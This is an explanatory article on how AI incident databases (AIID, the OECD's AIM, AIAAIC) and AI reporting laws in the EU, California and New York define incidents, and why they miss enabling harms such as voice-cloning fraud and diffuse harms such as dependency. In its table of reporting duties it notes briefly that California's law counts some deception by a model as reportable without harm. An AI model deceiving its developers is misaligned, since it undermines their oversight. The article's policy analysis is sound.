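# Why AI incident databases miss indirect and enabling harms

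## Incident databases and the harms in question

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused or contributed to harm, according to news reports, court filings or other public accounts. Its entries range from fatal crashes of self-driving cars to arrests after false facial recognition matches and fraud using cloned voices. Engineers search such databases for failures in systems like their own. Researchers, journalists and officials also count the entries to judge which harms are growing and where to act.

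An incident database entry requires an event and someone who noticed that an AI system was involved. Some harms lack at least one of these. A swindler can defraud a family with a voice generator that works as its maker intended, and the family may never learn that software produced the voice. A population can grow dependent on chatbots without any single event that a database could record. People already use incident counts in research, standards and insurance models, so it matters how much of this harm the databases miss and whether their definitions are the cause.

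### Why anyone keeps such records

AI incident databases follow the model of aviation, where an accident is an event with substantial damage or loss of life, and an incident is one in which the risk of an accident rose substantially. A small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out and an accident if it burns them. Investigators file both in a shared archive, with flight data and expert findings on technical and human causes. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and McGregor (2020) partly credits the archive in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*.

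McGregor, a machine learning researcher, had begun building an equivalent for AI in late 2018 because he thought companies kept repeating mistakes for lack of a common record of them. A second model was cybersecurity's Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures register, which numbers each publicly known software flaw so that everyone can refer to the same one. The 2020 paper lists product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers as the database's intended readers. A product manager planning a video recommender for children should find Incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos, and write the product's requirements accordingly. A risk officer about to launch automatic translation on a social network should find the incident in which police arrested a user whose "good morning" had been translated as "attack them". In both cases a product failed, and a company building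 a similar product can take precautions.

The analogy with aviation encourages that emphasis. An aircraft's involvement in its own crash is obvious, and investigators can usually examine the wreckage. An air-safety archive has no reason to include a smuggler's uneventful flight, even though the aircraft made the smuggling possible. Unlike the air-safety archives they are modeled on, AI incident databases do include cases in which the technology worked and a person abused it. But their editors work mainly from press reports and have nothing like a flight recorder to consult.

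### The two main databases

McGregor founded the AI Incident Database (AIID), and the Responsible AI Collaborative, an organisation set up to look after it, now runs it. Members of the public submit links, mostly to news articles, and human editors decide what becomes an entry. The database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026 (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*), and its numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The site's leaderboard credits Atherton, the lead editor, with 902 new incidents, more than half of the total, so one person's choices about what to look for visibly affect the collection.

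The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Software collects clusters of news articles about the same event, and language models sort the clusters. In spring 2026, AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are harms that have not yet happened. By 10 November, it listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards combined.

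AIM had about six times as many incidents as AIID in the spring, but not necessarily six times as many harms. AIM can list articles about the same event as separate entries if they appear more than four days apart, and it includes some general stories about trends. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found 77 full matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and trend stories.

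### Incidents, hazards and near misses

An AI incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Aviation uses "incident" for an event that stopped short of serious harm, which continues to cause confusion. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident but has not done so. A near miss is an event that almost caused harm.

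AIID counts near misses as incidents, while AIM classes them as hazards and reserves the word incident for harm that has happened. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) cites AIID's Incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights, as an example of behaviour that would have caused harm but for other circumstances. When police in Quilmes, Argentina, raided the home of a 15-year-old who had used ChatGPT to plan a possible school attack, the OECD software behind AIM labelled the case a hazard because nobody had been harmed. It gave the same label to a bank chief executive's warning about job cuts and to a forum in Beijing at which experts called for talks on military AI. AIM's hazard count is therefore not a count of near misses, because it also includes warnings and policy discussions.

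Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system that does this for AI.

### Four ways for harm to reach a victim

When a delivery robot drives into a pedestrian, the harm is direct because no one else's decision comes between the robot's action and the injury. AIID's entries from the summer of 2026 include a robotaxi that struck two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, China, and delivery robots that crashed into bus shelters in Chicago.

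Indirect harm reaches the victim through another person's decision or through a wider social process. For example, a doctor might trust an AI system's misreading of a scan and treat the patient wrongly. Police in Florida appear to have made the same kind of mistake when they arrested Robert Dillon after an allegedly false match by facial recognition software.

Enabling harm is harm done by a third party for whom a working AI system made the act possible, cheaper, faster or larger. AIID includes a May 2026 case from the San Francisco Bay Area in which a fraudster cloned a daughter's voice and telephoned her mother, pretending to have kidnapped the daughter. It is hard to tell how much the AI added to harms of this kind. An AIM entry from September 2026 describes a syndicate in Taiwan whose members used voice-changing and deepfake software to pose as women in romance scams, taking more than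 NT$900 million from over 20,000 victims. Romance scams are much older than this software, so the harm attributable to AI depends on what the syndicate would have done without it, using whatever other tools it could find. The explanation on the OECD page calls the AI "pivotal in enabling the scam's scale and effectiveness" but does not estimate how many of the victims would have escaped without it.

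Diffuse harm spreads over many people or a long time, and has no single event to report. For example, a population might slowly come to depend on chatbots for thinking it used to do itself. AIM picked up a similar case in September 2026, when an international team published a study that modeled language models as a "cognitive virus" and warned of widespread dependency. The OECD software filed it as a hazard, which was reasonable because the study was theoretical and reported no actual harm. But even a real and growing dependency might appear in the database only as warnings of this kind. A diffuse harm can enter the database as an incident when a legal process gives it a date. The incidents AIM listed on the same day included Iowa's plan for distributing $126 million from a settlement with Meta, whose platforms had allegedly damaged children's mental health through addictive features.

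Some harms are neither clearly direct nor clearly indirect. One example is a user's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, because the only decision between the chatbot's output and the death is the victim's own.

### Accident, misuse and structure

The distinction comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short essay by two political scientists, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). They observed that analysts had been dividing AI risks into accident risks, which come from systems that behave in unintended ways, and misuse risks, which come from people who use AI unethically. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the system that failed or the person who abused it, and suggest remedies aimed at that step, such as better engineering or punishing the culprit.

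Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third perspective, structure, which covers how a technology changes the situations in which people make decisions. They use the example of the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, its interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and so contributed to the outbreak and scope of the war. Historians still dispute this, but if it is true, the railways contributed to the harm while working as intended and without anyone misusing them. When the causes are structural, replacing one careless engineer or malicious user barely changes the risk. They suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the snow.

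The four kinds of harm follow this division fairly closely, but they are based on how past harms came about, whereas the 2019 essay classifies risks.

| Kind of harm | What comes between the AI system and the victim | Must the system fail? | Nearest category of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | No further person's decision | No, though it often does | Accident |
| Harm through a relied-on output | Someone who acts on a wrong output | Yes | Accident |
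| Enabling harm | Someone who uses the system to do harm | No | Misuse |
| Diffuse harm | Many people's behaviour over time | No | Structure |

The last column is only approximate. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary on the essay, points out that the structural category overlaps with the other two, as the essay's own main case shows. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system, but investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, when the new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The victim suffered a direct harm, which a database entry would naturally call a self-driving car crash, and the entry could easily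 omit the commercial pressure that explains it.

### The charge against the definitions

The criticism that incident databases have a blind spot combines two claims. The first is that their definitions fit events in which an AI system malfunctions better than events in which it works and the damage comes from elsewhere. The second is that enabling and diffuse harms are under-recorded as a result.

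AIID's founding paper gives the first claim some support. It uses the word "failures" throughout, and its stated purpose is to stop them recurring. But the definitions now in force are broader. The OECD's covers the use of an AI system as well as its malfunction, and indirect as well as direct harm. Paeth and colleagues, who include AIID's editors, write that they also index malicious use and harm to society where no technical fault occurred.

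Fraud is a difficult case for the second claim. Of the 148 entries that AIID added between May and July 2026, Atherton placed 27 under scams and impersonation, the largest group in the batch. But a database can contain many entries for one kind of harm and still miss most of the cases that occur. "Under-recorded" has to mean few entries relative to the harm in the world, and a count of entries alone cannot establish that.

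Diffuse harms may be missing from incident databases for reasons unrelated to how the databases define an incident. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children from three repositories, lists dependency and subtle persuasion among the harms that rarely produce a discrete event to report, and concludes that they are probably under-counted. Redrafting can fix a poor definition, but even a broader one will not capture harms that give journalists no event to write about. Recording those harms requires a different kind of data.

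### What people do with the counts

AIID had over 400,000 active users in 2025, and *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) lists central banks, intergovernmental organisations, consultants and compliance firms among those who rely on it. The general public mostly encounters it as a rising count of incidents. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, used AIID figures to report that incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) republishes the yearly totals as a chart. According to a note on the OECD's monitor, however, AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both trends can be correct, and a reader who sees only one will get the wrong impression.

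Researchers and policymakers use the same incident records. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to the US securities regulator. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, builds an incident index partly from AIID and concedes that public attention to AI by itself produces more reports. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, says that AIID helped lay the foundations for the OECD's common reporting framework, which led to work on international incident standards. Mengesha and colleagues, who consulted 42 AI risk and safety professionals between January and April 2026, noted several uses for better information on incident trends, including government research, advocacy, making the case for spending on AI governance, and updating the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

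Little can be concluded from a raw count of incidents. The count rises when people report more readily, when more people use AI, or when each use does more harm, and the total alone is not enough to tell which of these happened. It also rises when an editor investigates a particular topic. AIID's summer batch contains a cluster of entries from Kosovo because Atherton, struck by reports of manipulated media around an election there, searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as frequencies. Harms that are never recorded are a worse problem, because users may assume that no data means no harm. For example, an insurer that set its prices by incident counts alone would charge for the risks of voice cloning and robot crashes but not for the risk of dependency.

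## How public databases decide what to admit

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters between a harm and a database entry. They put the definition of an incident last because editors can apply it only to reports they have received, so a harm can go unrecorded without anyone having ruled it out. But the definition is the only filter that the databases set for themselves in writing. If they favour malfunctions on principle, their definitions should show that preference.

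### AIID's definition, phrase by phrase

The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment, and "where an AI system is implicated". The rules for applying this definition now fill a long manual, version 2 of the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, which Atherton and McGregor (2026) published on 1 October. The manual is long because computer scientists and philosophers have never agreed on what counts as AI. The editors therefore accept or reject reports under a set of rules that grows with experience, according to the database's *Defining an "AI Incident"*.

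The word "alleged" lowers the burden of proof, because editors record what a public source claims without ruling on whether it is true. Many of their titles therefore contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". The word also means that someone has to make the claim. In the blog version of *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) write that most decisions depend on whether someone is alleging that a case meets the criteria. A fraud victim who never suspects that software was involved will not make that allegation.

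An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. The editors record a near harm if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. A bank clerk who stops a customer from paying a scammer who uses voice cloning counts as outside help, so the attempted fraud is an incident even though nobody lost money.

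The word "event" excludes far more. McGregor and colleagues call their definition "eventy" and give three examples of news reports that fail it. The first was about an AI "prosecutor" that Chinese researchers had developed, but it had not yet harmed anyone. In the second, a writer warned that deepfakes brought new risks to internet relationships but gave no specific example. The third was about slight changes to street signs that could fool image-recognition software, but nobody had exploited the weakness. The deepfake article was about enabling harm, which the definition allows, and a single identifiable victim would probably have been enough for the case to be admitted.

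The word "harm" is much less of a barrier. Atherton and McGregor accept harm to institutions and social systems as well as to individuals. Their tags for harmed interests include environmental quality and "epistemic integrity", roughly people's ability to find out and check what is true.

An AI system is "implicated" if it played an important part in the chain of events, even if it was not the main cause. The editors ask whether, without the system, this specific harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way". That phrase makes a large difference for enabling harms such as voice-cloning scams. Swindlers impersonated relatives by telephone long before voice cloning, and some people who fall for a clone would also have fallen for a good mimic, so an editor could seldom tell whether a family would have lost its money anyway. It is much easier to say that the family would not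 have lost it in the same way, since without the clone they would not have heard a familiar voice. The rest of the manual supports reading the test this way. It lists impersonation and deception with AI among the ways a system can be implicated, and it classes a deepfake scam as misuse even if the generator worked as designed.

### Why AIID added issues and variants

By late 2022, two years after AIID's public launch, its editors had grouped more than 2,000 reports into over 300 incidents. They also had a backlog of reports that didn't meet the definition of an incident but seemed too informative to discard. At least nine were about facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces had deployed at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors were waiting for a documented case of the software misidentifying a Palestinian.

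McGregor and colleagues also considered admitting the checkpoint reports by treating the system's existence as itself an infringement of privacy and of the right not to suffer discrimination. The reports would still have to meet the requirement that the harm would not have occurred without AI. Palestinians might argue that the people running the checkpoints would harm them with or without the cameras, and the reports would then fail that requirement.

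AIID's solution was a second class of record, the issue, for an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". This is its nearest equivalent to what the OECD calls a hazard. Because of the words "or be detected", the class includes harms that are already happening unnoticed as well as harms that may never happen. If a technology is slowly damaging a population but nobody can identify an injured person, AIID files the reports as issues, alongside laboratory experiments that use street signs to trick AI systems.

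Variants help editors handle large numbers of incidents. If the checkpoint software misidentified hundreds of people, each case would be a separate event, and human editors could not write them all up. They can instead attach a case to the original record as a variant, meaning a distinct incident that involves the same system as a known one and has similar causes and harms. McGregor and colleagues also had in mind text and image generators, which can produce thousands of similar bad outputs.

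Recording cases as variants of an earlier incident works better for a known product that keeps failing than for fraud. Atherton and McGregor advise editors not to call a case a variant if the system is unknown in either event, and to link the two records as related incidents instead. People deceived by a cloned voice seldom learn which generator produced it, so their cases need separate, full records unless they belong to a larger operation that editors can treat as one incident. AIID's rules on variants therefore favour malfunctions, but only by making each one less work to enter.

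### What the current guide admits and refuses

Before creating an incident, an AIID editor asks whether there is a specific event, whether an AI system is identifiable, whether that system helped to cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. The source need not name the model, but it has to establish that some AI capability was involved. Atherton and McGregor illustrate the boundaries with examples, including these:

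| What the source describes | Usual decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A collision involving an automated driving system | Incident | A specific event with physical damage |
| A false AI-generated video of a candidate that prompts an official complaint | Incident | Someone used it in real politics and did harm |
| Invented citations in a document filed with a court | Incident | The error burdened the court and the parties |
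| The same error caught in a private draft | Product error or issue | Nobody relied on it |
| A paper showing that a type of model is open to a theoretical attack | Issue | No attack has taken place |
| Employee data exposed by ordinary access controls in a company's AI programme | Outside scope | AI did not cause the exposure |
| Thousands of users unable to reach a chatbot | Outside scope, unless serious harm followed | Inconvenience is not harm, whatever its scale |

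Several of the refused cases are malfunctions, such as a chatbot that goes offline or a drafting tool that invents a precedent. AIID admits these only if someone is harmed. It counts the false video as an incident even though the software did what its user wanted.

Diffuse harm is harder to admit under the guide. Editors presume against aggregate claims that they cannot trace to identifiable events, and they normally classify studies that report only a pattern as issues. They treat a statistical disparity in prices or rankings the same way until someone can trace it to particular transactions or decisions. Editors may depart from these presumptions when a source describes a bounded episode.

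These rules apply only to what people submit. By spring 2026, AIID had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. AIID's correspondence with its contributors, summarised by Mengesha and colleagues, indicates that most happen to read an article about an incident and then submit it. Some also set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search the foreign press. An editor checks whether the event is already in the database and, if it is, adds the article to the existing record, so a later lawsuit or regulator's notice does not normally create a new incident.

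### Cases that strain the rules

*Lessons for Editors*, in which Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 AIID incidents, describes the cases that fit these rules worst. Some have no clear beginning or end. In one, Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not establish when the algorithm entered the process, and it is just as hard to say when the harm stopped, because many children went into foster care. An AIID record still needs a date, and the current guide tells editors to use the date of the event or the first known harm, then that of a lawsuit or investigation, and the article's date only as a last resort.

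The Dutch case also shows how hard it is to decide what counts as one incident. Each family's case could be an incident, or the whole scandal could be one, and AIID has a single record for it. Influence campaigns raise the same difficulty because journalists often write about them as one continuing story. Under the 2026 guide, editors can create a record for a campaign and separate records for events within it, if each event is independently documented and useful to find. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to create a record for every post, transaction or target. This advice is sensible, but it obscures the scale of enabling harm in particular, because a romance-scam syndicate with 20,000 victims may get one entry, the same number as a delivery robot hitting a bus shelter.

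Harm to society as a whole is even harder to assess. AIID admitted Incident 348, a report that YouTube's recommendations had disproportionately shown claims of election fraud to users who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether anyone who saw those recommendations was directly harmed. They admit such cases because they think polarised politics can itself be a harm to society, though they find these incidents the hardest to analyse and compare. The report might be less likely to be admitted today, because an editor following the 2026 guide would have to decide whether one platform's recommendations around one election are a bounded episode or only a pattern.

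Finally, an editor may never be able to establish that a harm would not have occurred without the AI system. Logs can disappear, and no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. Paeth and colleagues argue that mandatory reporting would not entirely remove this uncertainty, and that databases should record it rather than reject the cases it affects.

### The OECD's wording

As written, the OECD's definition does not need such exceptions. It covers any "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm, so a case can qualify without a malfunction. The list consists of harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

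The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines incidents broadly enough that enabling harm almost certainly qualifies. "Use" includes deliberate misuse, and financial loss counts as harm to property. If a criminal clones a voice with a generator that works as intended and a family loses its savings, the cloning is "use" and the lost money is harm to "property". The harm still counts even though it depended on the criminal's decision, because the definition includes harm caused "indirectly". Hate speech and disinformation count as breaches of fundamental rights. The definition also covers "development", so it includes harms that arise before a product is widely available, such as when a company trains a model on copyrighted material.

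The OECD's definition also leaves more room than AIID's for diffuse harm. It includes a "circumstance", which need not be an event. Perset and Aranda explain that the phrase about a series of events covers small incidents that accumulate into a serious one, and they note that serious harms can be prolonged. However, while AIID accepts an allegation, the OECD's phrase "leads to" requires an AI system to have actually brought about the harm, which is hard to show when the harm is slow and has many causes.

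### How AIM applies it

AIM, the monitor built on this definition, starts from something narrower. Its raw material comes from Event Registry, a news intelligence service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening. Each such group counts as an event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out what has happened to these groups since November 2024:

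1. The software retrieves only groups that carry an AI-related tag, such as "generative AI" or "facial recognition".
2. A small language model reads a summary of each group and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify each article from its full text, and the commonest label wins. If two of the three articles about an incident read like reports of a hazard, the whole event becomes a hazard.
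4. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar entries and either merges it with one of them or creates a new entry.

The first step matters most for enabling harm because the later steps cannot recover a story it misses. If newspapers report a telephone fraud without mentioning AI, the story is unlikely to carry the tag. The vote among articles can also put a case in the wrong category. If most articles about a fraud focus on a police warning about future calls, the models may well classify it as a hazard even though a victim has already paid.

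This process reduces about 1,000 AI-related events a day to either 10 or 30 entries; the OECD gives both figures on the same page. AIM grew by about 4,400 entries between spring and November 2026, which fits the higher figure better.

AIM's four-day limit on adding articles to an entry tends to produce duplicates, because coverage often continues for months or years. Mengesha and colleagues point out that analysis and trend stories follow the first reports, so a death and the lawsuit over it can easily become two incidents. These duplicates inflated the results of their search for chatbot self-harm cases, as did stories that describe a pattern instead of a single case.

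Removing composites is the right way to count individual cases, but it discards stories about thousands of affected users, which are the closest thing AIM has to a record of diffuse harm. AIID has a few such entries too. When Mengesha and colleagues ran the same search there, the 12 matches for 2025 included one based on OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal ideation and one about chatbot personas designed to promote harm. Those two entries accounted for nearly all of the estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms.

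The complaint about malfunctions applies better to AIM's earlier method. The OECD's *Event Registry data*, which describes how the monitor worked before November 2024, defined an incident or hazard as an "unexpected or unintended event" involving AI systems that could result in harm, potential harm or merely "deviations from expected performance". A successful fraud fits this definition badly because the fraudster intended it, although the old list of harm types included deception and coercion. The OECD is now relabelling the older entries by the current method. Until it finishes, differences between AIM's figures from before and after the change may partly reflect the new method.

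### AIAAIC: sudden and public

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), a third public collection, accepts legal dockets and research reports as well as news, according to *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024). Its 2025 definition of an incident, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, is "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". The event must also take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and cause or potentially cause harm. An earlier version, in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), did not require actual or potential harm, and neither version mentions malfunction.

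The condition "becomes public" also applies in practice at AIID and AIM, because they rely on public sources. "Sudden" is stricter than anything in their definitions, and it fits poorly with AIAAIC's own interests. Abercrombie and colleagues, who drew on the repository to classify harms into 69 specific kinds, cite teenage addiction to social media and data centres that deplete local water supplies, neither of which happens suddenly. The repository has a separate class of issues, which presumably includes most slow harms. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) counted 411 issues and 1,009 incidents in the repository in September 2024.

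### One fraud and one slow decline

Two invented cases show where the rules differ. In the first, a retired man gets a call from someone who sounds like his grandson and says he is in jail and needs bail. He sends $9,000. There is no recording, and a local newspaper quotes a police officer saying that criminals can now clone voices. In the second, a large survey finds that students who use chatbots every day have become steadily worse at writing without them.

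| Rule | The possible voice clone | The decline in writing |
|---|---|---|
| AIID's definition | "Alleged" lets it in if a source claims that this voice was cloned. Otherwise it stops at "implicated". | It stops at "event" and becomes an issue. |
| OECD's definition | "Use" and "indirectly" let it in if there was a clone. Otherwise it stops at "AI systems". | "Circumstance" lets it in, but it may stop at "leads to". |
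| AIM's process | It can enter if the article carries an AI tag, as an incident or a hazard. | It can enter when the survey makes the news, probably as a hazard. |
| AIAAIC's definition | It is a sudden loss, but it stops at "becomes public" if the man tells nobody. | It stops at "sudden". |

Whether AIID can admit the fraud case depends on one sentence in a local newspaper. The officer was talking about criminals in general, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors to check that a source calls the material AI-generated and does not merely suspect it. Had the officer said that this caller used a clone, the editors could have admitted the case with a "reportedly". If the claim were later discredited, they might have to reclassify or remove the record. They would not need to ask whether the voice generator had malfunctioned.

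The survey, by contrast, clearly identifies the technology the students used, but it offers no particular day, student or decision for a record to describe. If a university had introduced a chatbot in one course and the students had then failed an exam they would otherwise have passed, an AIID editor might treat that as a bounded event. If the same harm were spread over a whole country, the editor would still class it as an issue. AIM could list the survey as soon as newspapers covered it, but the entry would record the publication of a finding and would count once, however many students were affected.

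Requiring an event excludes almost all diffuse harm, while requiring an identifiable AI system excludes enabling harms when there is little evidence that AI was involved. None of the three current definitions requires a malfunction, and AIID's editors reject many malfunctions. Malfunctions still have an advantage because they make the AI system easier to identify. When a driverless car hits a wall or a legal brief cites a nonexistent case, the error itself suggests that software was involved, whereas the victim of a good voice clone has no reason to suspect it.

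## What AI laws require to be reported

AI incident databases depend on what journalists and other outsiders learn. Reporting laws could reveal some of the enabling harms that the databases miss, because a law can require a company to disclose a harm that nobody else has noticed, and the company may have logs that show what its system did. But each law has a trigger, the combination of event, harm and causal link that obliges a company to report, and the company doesn't have to disclose anything that doesn't meet it.

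The table compares the reporting triggers in the European Union, California and New York. It draws on the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (September 2025), the legal definitions collected by Sidhu and colleagues, and Fischer and Presta's article *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

| Duty | Who reports | Event | Harm and causal link | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to a national authority | An "incident or malfunctioning" of the system | It "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
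| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | A "serious incident", which the Act defines only for AI systems | Left to a code of practice and Commission guidelines | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | One of four "critical safety incidents" | Death, bodily injury or catastrophe, except that some deception by a model counts without any harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
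| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as California | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours |

### What the EU counts as a serious incident

Article 73 places the main reporting duty on the provider, the company that supplies the AI system. A deployer, such as a bank or hospital that uses the system, must alert the provider and the authorities if it identifies a serious incident. A deployer that cannot reach the provider takes over the provider's duties.

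Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring, remote biometric identification and safety components of critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. An ordinary voice generator is not on the list. If a scammer uses one to imitate a man's grandson, its provider does not have to report it under Article 73, however much money the man loses.

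The Act's definition of a serious incident closely resembles the OECD's definition of an AI incident, and both include the phrase "directly or indirectly leads to". But the OECD's definition covers the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, while the Act's refers only to an "incident or malfunctioning" and doesn't mention use. The Act doesn't define "incident", so whether enabling harms qualify depends heavily on how that word is interpreted.

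The Commission's draft guidance defines "incident" narrowly. Drawing on a survey of other EU laws, it describes an incident as "a not planned/programmed deviation in the characteristics of performance". It describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or to achieve the performance that the provider stated in the technical documentation. Because the two descriptions overlap so much, the Commission advises against a strict distinction and says that both words are used to emphasise malfunctions. Its examples are all failures of the system, namely misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

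### What "indirectly" means in the draft guidance

Under the draft, the incident or malfunction caused the harm if, without it, "the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred", or probably would not have. Lawyers call this a but-for test. It resembles the test that AIID's editors apply, but an AIID editor imagines events without the AI system, while a provider following the draft imagines the same system working properly. When a cloned voice deceives a grandfather, he might well have kept his money without the voice generator, but removing the generator's errors would have made no difference because it made none.

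The Commission gives four examples of indirect causation:

- An AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, and a physician makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision that harms the patient.
- A credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable, and the lender refuses a loan.
- A system classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.
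- A recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who remain.

In every example, the system produces a wrong or biased output and someone relies on it. "Indirectly" here means harm that results from relying on such an output. This does extend the law beyond direct harm, because a provider can't argue that the doctor or the lender made the final decision. (Where the system is itself a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and device law governs the rest.) But none of the examples involves someone using a working system to harm another person.

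Some harms caused by relying on an AI system's output would still fail the draft's other conditions. The Commission wants providers to report breaches of fundamental rights only if the interference is significant and large in scale. A single refused loan, like the one in the Commission's own example, would be unlikely to meet that standard. The criteria for serious harm to property fit broken objects better than stolen savings. Damage is serious if it leaves the property unfit for its purpose, and it should exceed 5% of the purchase price, although the Commission also considers the effect on people's livelihoods.

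However, the large-scale condition has the unexpected benefit of covering one kind of diffuse harm. The Commission's examples of reportable breaches include a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region, and an electricity-rationing system that uses a stand-in for household income and systematically cuts power to poor areas. A provider could report either pattern without naming any victims, whereas AIID's editors would normally file it as an issue. But both harms begin with a biased system. The slow decline of students' writing would not qualify, because the chatbots were working properly.

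The draft also lists public health and the functioning of democratic institutions among the collective interests that a "widespread infringement" can harm. However, the Commission explains that the rule on widespread infringements applies only to events that already qualify as serious incidents. The rule therefore shortens the deadline for reporting those events but does not make other kinds of diffuse harm reportable.

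### Whether an enabling harm could qualify

One passage in the draft might seem to cover enabling harms. The Commission limits causation to cases where people use the system in line with its intended purpose "and reasonably foreseeable misuse". It excludes incidents caused by users' wrong and unexpected use or unexpected errors. A crime that the provider could have foreseen would apparently meet this condition.

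Suppose a police officer uses a high-risk facial recognition system to find a former partner who has gone into hiding, and then seriously injures her. The harm is severe enough to be reportable, the officer would not have found her without the system, and a provider could easily have foreseen that some officers would abuse it. But the system identified her correctly, so it did not deviate from its planned performance. Under the draft's interpretation, no incident occurred and the provider has nothing to report.

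The answer changes if the technical documentation said the system would block any search without a case number, and the block failed. The draft's definition of malfunction includes falling short of the stated performance under reasonably foreseeable misuse, so this would be a malfunction that led to serious injury. An enabling harm can therefore qualify, but only if a documented safeguard also fails. A provider that never documented a safeguard would not have to report the same crime, so the rule rewards less careful companies.

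The Act itself can be read more broadly. If an incident is just a kind of performance failure, the words "incident or" add almost nothing to "malfunctioning", and lawyers usually assume that every word in a statute has a purpose. The Commission also wants EU reporting to align with the OECD's framework where possible, and the OECD's definition includes harmful use. A court could reasonably conclude that the officer's search was an incident, but a provider deciding whether to report it is more likely to follow the Commission's examples.

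The Act deals with some enabling harms by other means. The 2026 amendments added AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, such as "nudification" apps, to its list of banned practices, with effect from December 2026. The ban may prevent some of this harm, but it does not require anyone to report the cases that still occur.

### When Article 73 takes effect

The September 2025 text is a draft. The European Commission invited comments on it until 7 November 2025, and the consultation page, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), has no final version. The Commission asked in particular for examples of how the rules interact with other reporting laws. The final text could also add an example of enabling harm or state that such harms fall outside the definition.

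Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) reports that standalone systems, such as recruitment and credit scoring tools, now have until December 2027, and safety components of regulated products until August 2028. Since Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, its reporting duty will presumably start to matter on those dates. Nobody yet knows how providers will interpret "indirectly" when they have 15 days to decide on a real case.

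### The separate duty for general-purpose models

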